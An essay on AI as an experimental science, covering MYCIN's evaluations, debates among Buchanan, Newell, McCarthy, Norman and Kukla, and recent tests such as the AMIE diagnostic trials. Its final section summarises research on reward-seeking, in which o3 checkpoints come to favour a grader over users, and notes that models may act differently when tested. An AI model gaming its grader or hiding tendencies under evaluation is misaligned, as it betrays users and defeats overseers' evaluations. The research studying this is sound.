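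The experiment helps explain how MYCIN could perform well although its method of combining evidence was unsound. It also makes MYCIN's good score in the meningitis study poor evidence for certainty factors, since the program would have done about as well with much cruder ones. But the analysis compared MYCIN only with itself, so an unchanged treatment was not necessarily a good one. Rounding also raises some numbers and lowers others, so the errors may partly cancel out. Raising all the factors together might have affected the results more. In a field where a program has to name the single best diagnosis, small differences between numbers could matter much more.

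### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

The team had intended from the start to test MYCIN on hospital wards, but they never did. By 1977 they had largely stopped developing its knowledge of infectious disease, and in 1978 they retired that knowledge base.

Money was part of the reason. Medical funding agencies wanted finished programs that they could send to hospitals, and Buchanan and Shortliffe could not persuade any agency to pay for both the medicine and the AI research. They submitted separate proposals, and after three years of support from the National Institutes of Health, only the AI side received funding. The medical collaborators were also moving on. MYCIN ran only on the kind of computer research laboratories had, and the team did not much want to rewrite a large program for smaller machines.

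Doctors had their own reasons to avoid MYCIN. A consultation meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, though some of the answers were already on other computers in the same building. Doctors could not enter an important fact until the program prompted them for it. Most would rather have phoned a specialist. The physicians the team met every day worked in a teaching hospital and may not have needed the help, so the team was designing largely for doctors elsewhere, whom they seldom met.

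Buchanan and Shortliffe came to think they had been naive to believe in what they call the "better mousetrap" theory, that if they built an excellent program for an important problem, other people would use it. None of the reasons they give for MYCIN's absence from the wards is that it gave bad advice, so its absence is not evidence against the meningitis study. But these are mostly the builders' own explanations, and without a ward trial nobody could measure how much each obstacle mattered. They had more success with ONCOCIN, a later program for managing cancer treatment. They chose that field largely because doctors already recorded their patients' data on a flow sheet, which gave the program a natural way to take in information.

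### Newell on case-study science

Allen Newell, another of AI's founders, had been urging researchers to draw more science from expert systems. The editors told him their book was partly a response and invited him to write the foreword.

Newell describes AI as "case-study science with a vengeance". Each program is a data point, but it combines many mechanisms, most of them familiar and a few new, so it is hard to work out what any one of them contributed. Researchers also have little incentive to try. A program that performs well and does something new has already justified the effort of building it, so its builders can go on to the next one with only some general remarks about why it worked. Newell concedes that this is too harsh, because other engineers learn a lot by studying and copying a successful program. But he thinks genuine understanding requires explicit theories that researchers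 repeatedly test and modify, and he finds no alternative in the history of science.

He thought the book made real progress because it documented a network of studies, replacing the simple story of a team that designed, built, demonstrated and refined a single system. He considered EMYCIN an important way of passing on what the team had learned, because other people could study and use it, though he noted that they could evaluate it only by general discussion and experience. He also thought the lessons in the last chapter contributed to the understanding of expert systems, but observed that the editors had to settle for qualitative discussion. This seems right for most of that chapter, but Clancey and Cooper's experiment is an exception because it isolated one mechanism and measured its effect.

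### The general argument

In *Artificial intelligence as an experimental science*, Buchanan (1988) extended the argument from MYCIN to the whole field. The chapter appeared in *Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection edited by the philosopher James Fetzer. He points out that observation and experiment have improved our understanding of the natural world for centuries. AI studies different phenomena, but Buchanan sees no compelling reason to think the same methods will not work there.

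This is a cautious argument, since an opponent would have to find the relevant difference between AI and physics. The analogy alone cannot show that experiments on programs will be informative. Cases like the dispute over certainty factors are better support, because there an experiment made progress on a question the team had failed to resolve by discussion.

Buchanan describes the chapter as largely an account of how AI research is done, but also as a prescription for making it more productive. Readers can check the account against what researchers do, and it fits MYCIN's history only loosely, since the team recognised many of its hypotheses afterwards. The prescription requires some reason to think that researchers would learn more by planning their experiments, and MYCIN's untidy history provides one. If the team had set a realistic standard of success before the first study, for instance,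 they would have known to include human prescribers from the beginning.

He also divided AI research into stages. In *How Evaluation Guides AI Research*, Cohen and Howe (1988) credit him with a model similar to their own, in which each stage calls for different kinds of evaluation. His colleagues at Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory worked in a comparable way. They called their methodology experimental and described its cycle in another progress report. They built a system to test a possible answer to a fundamental question, experimented with it to find the idea's strengths and limits, then redesigned and retested it. After that they tried to generalise the idea to other fields and published the details. MYCIN's nine steps were meant to produce a reliable tool, whereas this cycle was meant to produce knowledge for other researchers, which a program could provide even if it was never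 used in a hospital.

In "The Role of Experimentation in Artificial Intelligence", a paper published by the Royal Society in 1994, Buchanan argues that researchers can alter a program's design and control its surroundings in ways that are impossible with people. Clancey and Cooper's experiment, fifteen years earlier, is a good example. In a few runs on a computer, they could round off the confidence values of hundreds of MYCIN's medical rules, test the program on the same ten patients, and then restore the original values. A human specialist couldn't change and restore her opinions this way, or forget that she had seen the patients before. But the experimenters controlled only the program and the cases they gave it. To judge whether MYCIN's prescriptions were any good, the team had needed human specialists, who often disagreed with each other.

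## Objections, and how AI systems are tested now, 1987 to 2026

Buchanan's chapter first appeared as a Stanford technical report in 1987. That summer, subscribers to AIList, an electronic mailing list, argued about whether AI was a science, with Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, as the critic. John McCarthy replied in *AI and science* (1987) and kept Norman's two messages in the same file.

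Norman's first message responded to subscribers' theories about why the television programme *The Six Million Dollar Man* showed its hero in slow motion when he was supposed to be running very fast. Norman told them to ask the film-makers, who might have wanted to stretch out the film or might have hit the wrong switch. He said only experiments could answer the separate question of why the effect works on viewers. He thought AI researchers were just as casual about the human mind, making up explanations without collecting data.

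A few days later, Norman went further and agreed with Nils Nilsson, who had written one of the standard AI textbooks, that AI was engineering and had no empirical content. Norman had objected when Nilsson said this at a recent conference at MIT. Now he wrote that the textbooks covered logic, programming and the representation of knowledge, but not how to test a theory, compare it with a rival or decide what counts as evidence. He allowed that AI might develop its own methods rather than copy those of existing sciences.

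Norman's criticism is a fair description of much early AI, and MYCIN's builders had the same worry when they decided that anecdotes were not enough. It fits MYCIN less well, because by 1987 the project had published a blinded comparison with human prescribers and a book with a chapter on evaluation. Norman was also mainly concerned with theories of human thought, which Buchanan's group did not claim to offer.

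McCarthy agreed that AI needed controlled experiments, whether or not it met somebody's definition of a science. If every goal could be stated as a linear programming problem, which involves finding the best values of several quantities under fixed constraints, AI would be linear programming and researchers could rely on theorems. But in most problems, the goals, possible actions and available information are related in more complicated ways. Nobody had a mathematical account of the general problem, and what we know of human intelligence suggested to McCarthy that there might not be one. He concluded that AI was "to a substantial degree an experimental science".

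This is a better argument than Buchanan's analogy with physics because it gives a reason why AI researchers need experiments, but it does not show that the experiments will be good. McCarthy conceded that some of Norman's complaints were valid, but said that nobody had yet worked out how to isolate the mechanisms of intelligence or design experiments worth repeating, so "it isn't just a question of deciding to be virtuous".

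He also wanted researchers to choose different problems. Geneticists study fruit flies because they are convenient, and the Russian computer scientist Alexander Kronrod had called chess the fruit fly of AI. Research funders preferred practical problems, which McCarthy compared to making geneticists work on elephants because elephants are useful. MYCIN addressed a practical problem, and its team had to rely on specialists' opinions, whereas a chess game has an undisputed result. But a chess program could not have taught the team much about dealing with missing laboratory results or doctors who dislike typing.

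### Building too much and testing too little

In 1988, Paul Cohen and Adele Howe of the University of Massachusetts made a complaint similar to Norman's and tried to supply some of what was missing. (Paul Cohen is not the Stanley Cohen who worked on MYCIN.) Their model of research, which they compared to Buchanan's, has five stages. Researchers narrow a topic to a task and a rough idea of how to do it, design a method, build a program, design experiments on it, and run them and analyse the results. They then use what they learned to start the cycle again.

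Cohen and Howe thought that researchers "build too many systems and evaluate too few". Programming that begins as a way to explore an idea easily turns into an effort to finish the system, and its builders forget that they wanted to learn about the method. Cohen and Howe also wanted researchers to choose a standard of success before building a program, and admitted that they had once failed to do this. They had written a program to put together investment portfolios, with a vague plan to compare its portfolios with a professional manager's. They discovered too late that the comparison was impossible, because two good portfolios rarely match.

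When answers vary this much, an expert has to judge the program's answers directly. Cohen and Howe considered this a weaker test because the expert may be too generous, and because it can't show whether the program is better than the expert. The first two MYCIN studies had the second fault, and the meningitis study largely corrected it.

Another program of theirs designed mechanical parts such as pulley systems. Howe ran 125 experiments on different configurations of it, removing selected components to see how the designs changed. This method, called ablation, was the only way they had to find out how the components affected each other. If two components can each perform the other's function, removing either one makes no difference, so a researcher will wrongly conclude that the program needs neither unless they also test it with both removed.

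The MYCIN team had described but not solved the problem that a good design choice can hide a bad one. Ablation offers a way around this, but only if the program still runs after a part is removed. Many AI programs of the time did not, so Cohen and Howe suggested replacing a sophisticated component with a crude one in those cases, much as Clancey and Cooper had done with MYCIN's certainty factors.

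Cohen and Howe warned against importing methods from other fields, particularly the behavioural sciences, because they expected those methods to hinder AI research. The warning is reasonable if it means that researchers should not run a statistical test just because psychologists do. But MYCIN's evaluations improved most when the team adopted blinding and a human comparison group, both of which medical researchers already used. The methods that AI researchers had to invent themselves were mostly for the other kind of experiment, in which they take a program apart.

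### Whether a program can teach us about the world

The philosopher Andre Kukla had a more basic objection. In a 1989 article, he argued that AI is an a priori discipline, like mathematics, in which people can establish results by reasoning alone. Davor Pećnjak sets out this argument and replies to it in *Umjetna inteligencija* ("Artificial Intelligence", 2010). Kukla's main premise is that AI consists of constructing programs, and that the steps a program takes follow deductively from its instructions. If so, anyone with enough time could work out on paper what MYCIN would prescribe for a particular patient, and running the program only saves labour.

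Newell and his long-time collaborator Herbert Simon had claimed that AI was empirical because it supported the hypothesis that physical systems are capable of intelligent action, which was contingent, meaning that it could have been false. Kukla answered that reasoning alone can sometimes establish a contingent truth. His example was the statement that Fermat's mathematical intuitions were always correct. This claim about one man's mind might have been false, but checking it would require proving Fermat's last theorem, which is pure mathematics.

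Pećnjak points out that a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is not enough to check Kukla's statement. Andrew Wiles published one in 1995, but it doesn't cover Fermat's other intuitions. A historian would also have to find out what all of those were, and that takes evidence. The point seems right and also applies to AI. A deduction about what a program will do supports a claim about intelligence only if we also know that doing it takes intelligence.

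His other reply is less convincing. He argues that programmers draw on empirical knowledge of how people solve problems, so their programs are partly empirical. MYCIN did contain a great deal of medical experience. But Kukla could accept that a program's ideas came from experience and still say that its behaviour follows by deduction, just as a geometer may get the idea for a theorem from looking at a bridge and still prove it by deduction.

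In 1994 Kukla examined what he called medium AI, the study of intelligence in computational systems generally. This is close to what Buchanan thought the field was about. Kukla concluded that medium AI was a mixture of experimental mathematics and engineering.

Kukla's description suits some of the MYCIN experiments. Clancey and Cooper's results, for example, follow by arithmetic from the rules, the ten cases and the rounding scheme. But nobody could deduce from MYCIN's code how many specialists in the meningitis study would accept its prescriptions, because that depended on the specialists as well as the program. Buchanan's position is therefore stronger for experiments whose results depend on something outside the computer.

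*Are AI and mechanics empirical disciplines?* (1999) argues that one argument for the a priori view commits the "identification fallacy", which is confusing statements about an abstract model with discoveries about the physical object it represents. A student can deduce how an ideal pendulum swings but has to observe a real one to see whether it swings that way, and people don't conclude from the deduction that mechanics is a branch of mathematics. This is a good reply for computers as physical machines, but a weaker one for Clancey and Cooper's experiment, where nobody doubted that the computer was doing the arithmetic correctly.

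Simon (1993) defended the experimental view in a talk to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, and again in a 1995 paper, "Artificial Intelligence: An Empirical Science". He worried that the field's main journal had drifted from describing and evaluating programs to proving theorems. In his account, most of what researchers had learned in 35 years came from building many programs, examining their performance and looking for components the successful ones shared. He expected theories of AI to resemble those of molecular biology or geophysics, which mostly describe how things are organised, and said that AI had no equivalent of Newton's three laws of motion.

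This does not refute Kukla, since mathematicians also learn from examples and may still prove their results later. Simon's case is about what people can find out in practice. If a program's behaviour is too complicated to deduce, an experiment is the only evidence available, whatever philosophers call it. One weakness of his method is that programs may share a component only because their builders copied one another. Several systems used backward chaining because their builders had started from EMYCIN, so the number of systems using it is not evidence that expert performance requires it.

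### A language model against physicians

The argument from complexity is much stronger for large language models, the programs behind modern chatbots. A doctor could read one of MYCIN's rules and dispute it. A language model produces text using billions of numbers adjusted in training, and nobody can work out its medical advice by reading them, so its developers have to run it to find out what it advises.

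Buchanan's standard was that researchers should state what they are testing, control the comparison and analyse the result. Three lines of recent research show how far tests of AI systems meet it. The researchers had their own purposes, so the comparison with Buchanan is retrospective.

The closest successor to the meningitis study is a series of tests of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a Google language model that interviews patients and proposes diagnoses. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) describes the first comparison with primary care physicians. The comparison used a format from medical schools, in which trained actors play patients and examiners assess how each candidate handles the consultation. Clinical providers in Canada, Britain and India supplied the 149 scenarios. AMIE and a physician consulted with the actors by text chat, in random order, then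 answered questions about the case. The actors and specialist physicians rated both.

AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians', whether the researchers counted only the first diagnosis on each list or the first three. The test improved on the meningitis study by using almost fifteen times as many cases and by requiring AMIE to ask for the facts, whereas MYCIN had worked from prepared summaries. The researchers also scored each diagnosis against a scenario with a known answer, so the results depended less on whether specialists agreed.

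Using text chat made the study less realistic, because physicians usually see or at least hear their patients, and a chat removes much of what they would notice. The researchers wrote that their study "should not be regarded as representative of usual practice". *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) addressed part of this problem by letting the actors send images during the chat, though they still did not know whether a physician or AMIE was replying.

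In August 2026, *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* reported tests of AMIE on video calls. A pilot with 20 scenarios compared six arrangements, with AMIE and physicians each working by text, audio and video. The main study used 100 more scenarios and kept three of these arrangements: AMIE by text, AMIE by video with sound, and physicians by video with sound.

This design tests a feature of the program as well as the whole program. The difference between the two AMIE arrangements shows how much AMIE gains from seeing and hearing the patient, which is the sort of question Cohen and Howe wanted ablation to answer. The main study cannot show how much the physicians gain, because none of them worked by text. Only the pilot can show that, and it used just 20 scenarios. The study was also only partially blinded, which is hard to avoid on video because an actor can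 presumably tell a physician from a program.

Unlike MYCIN, AMIE has also been used in a working clinic. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), it interviewed patients before they saw their doctors. The study had no comparison group of patients who went without AMIE, so it could not show whether AMIE improved care.

The study's comparison of AMIE's diagnoses with the doctors' was also unequal. The doctors had more information, including AMIE's own interview and summary. AMIE tended to list more possible diagnoses, so when the researchers shortened long lists before comparing them, they had to cut AMIE's most often. They concluded that AMIE needed to pay more attention to cost and practicality, a weakness they could easily have missed in a test with actors. But they lost much of their control over the comparison by moving to a clinic, which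 is a good reason to test performance formally first, as Buchanan recommends in his nine steps.

### What happens to the people who use it

A program can give excellent answers without making its users any better at their work. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models helped novices work in a physical laboratory. Models had been outscoring experts on written biology tests, including questions about planning and troubleshooting experiments, which raised the worry that they could help an untrained person do dangerous work. But a written test does not measure manual skill, or whether a novice knows what to ask and can use the answer.

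The researchers recruited 153 novices and randomly assigned them to work with or without help from language models. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may already differ from those who don't. The team registered its plans in advance and fixed the statistical analysis before learning which group had used the models, and independent judges decided whether the novices had succeeded. These steps prevented the researchers from switching to a question with a more favorable answer after seeing the data, which was possible in much of the work on MYCIN.

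The trial found no significant difference between the groups in completing a core set of laboratory tasks. This is good evidence against a very large effect, but the trial could have missed a moderate one. Suppose each group had 76 or 77 people, and half of the unaided novices could do a task. By a rough calculation, the models would have had to raise that to about 66% for the difference to be statistically significant. If only 5% could do it unaided, the rate would have had to nearly triple.

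The result also applies to the models of mid-2025, which are much weaker than those of late 2026. The meningitis study was out of date even sooner, because the team had retired that version of MYCIN before the results came out. A careful trial takes months to run and publish, and AI developers now release new models faster than that.

### Changing what a model believes

Clancey and Cooper could alter MYCIN directly because its certainty factors were written into its rules. A language model has no such list to edit, but researchers can change its behaviour with further training and measure the result. Højmark and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* to study a side effect of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often another program, scores the model's answers, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.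 The model may learn to do what its users want, but it may also learn to do whatever it expects a grader to reward, which the researchers call reward-seeking.

The two are hard to tell apart because they usually lead to the same answers. The researchers reasoned that if a model is seeking reward, its behaviour should change when its beliefs about the grader change. A "belief" here is information that the model has picked up in training and acts on. To change these beliefs, they trained the model on synthetic documents, which are texts written to present the new information as fact.

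The researchers taught the model that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers preferred another, then checked which preference it followed. Teaching it only about the grader would not have shown why its behavior changed. If the documents say that the grader prefers list comprehensions to for-loops, two ways of writing the same operation in a computer program, and the model starts writing list comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too.

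They did this with several versions of o3, an OpenAI model, from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. The later versions sided more with the grader. Comparing versions of one model is a good control, because a preference for list comprehensions shared by all the versions could not explain the difference.

Unlike MYCIN, a language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, so an ordinary test may not show how it usually behaves. Blinding the evaluators does not prevent this. Højmark and colleagues' method also helps with this problem, because they put the conflicting information into the model's training and the test questions do not have to mention it. They suggest that the same approach could measure other tendencies that models might hide.

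The comparison is valid only if the documents changed every version's beliefs to about the same extent. If later versions took in the information about the grader more readily, that alone might make them side with the grader more often. The evidence also comes from one training run. It supports the claim that reinforcement learning can be enough to make a model favour its grader, but it does not show how often this happens in models that have also had safety training.
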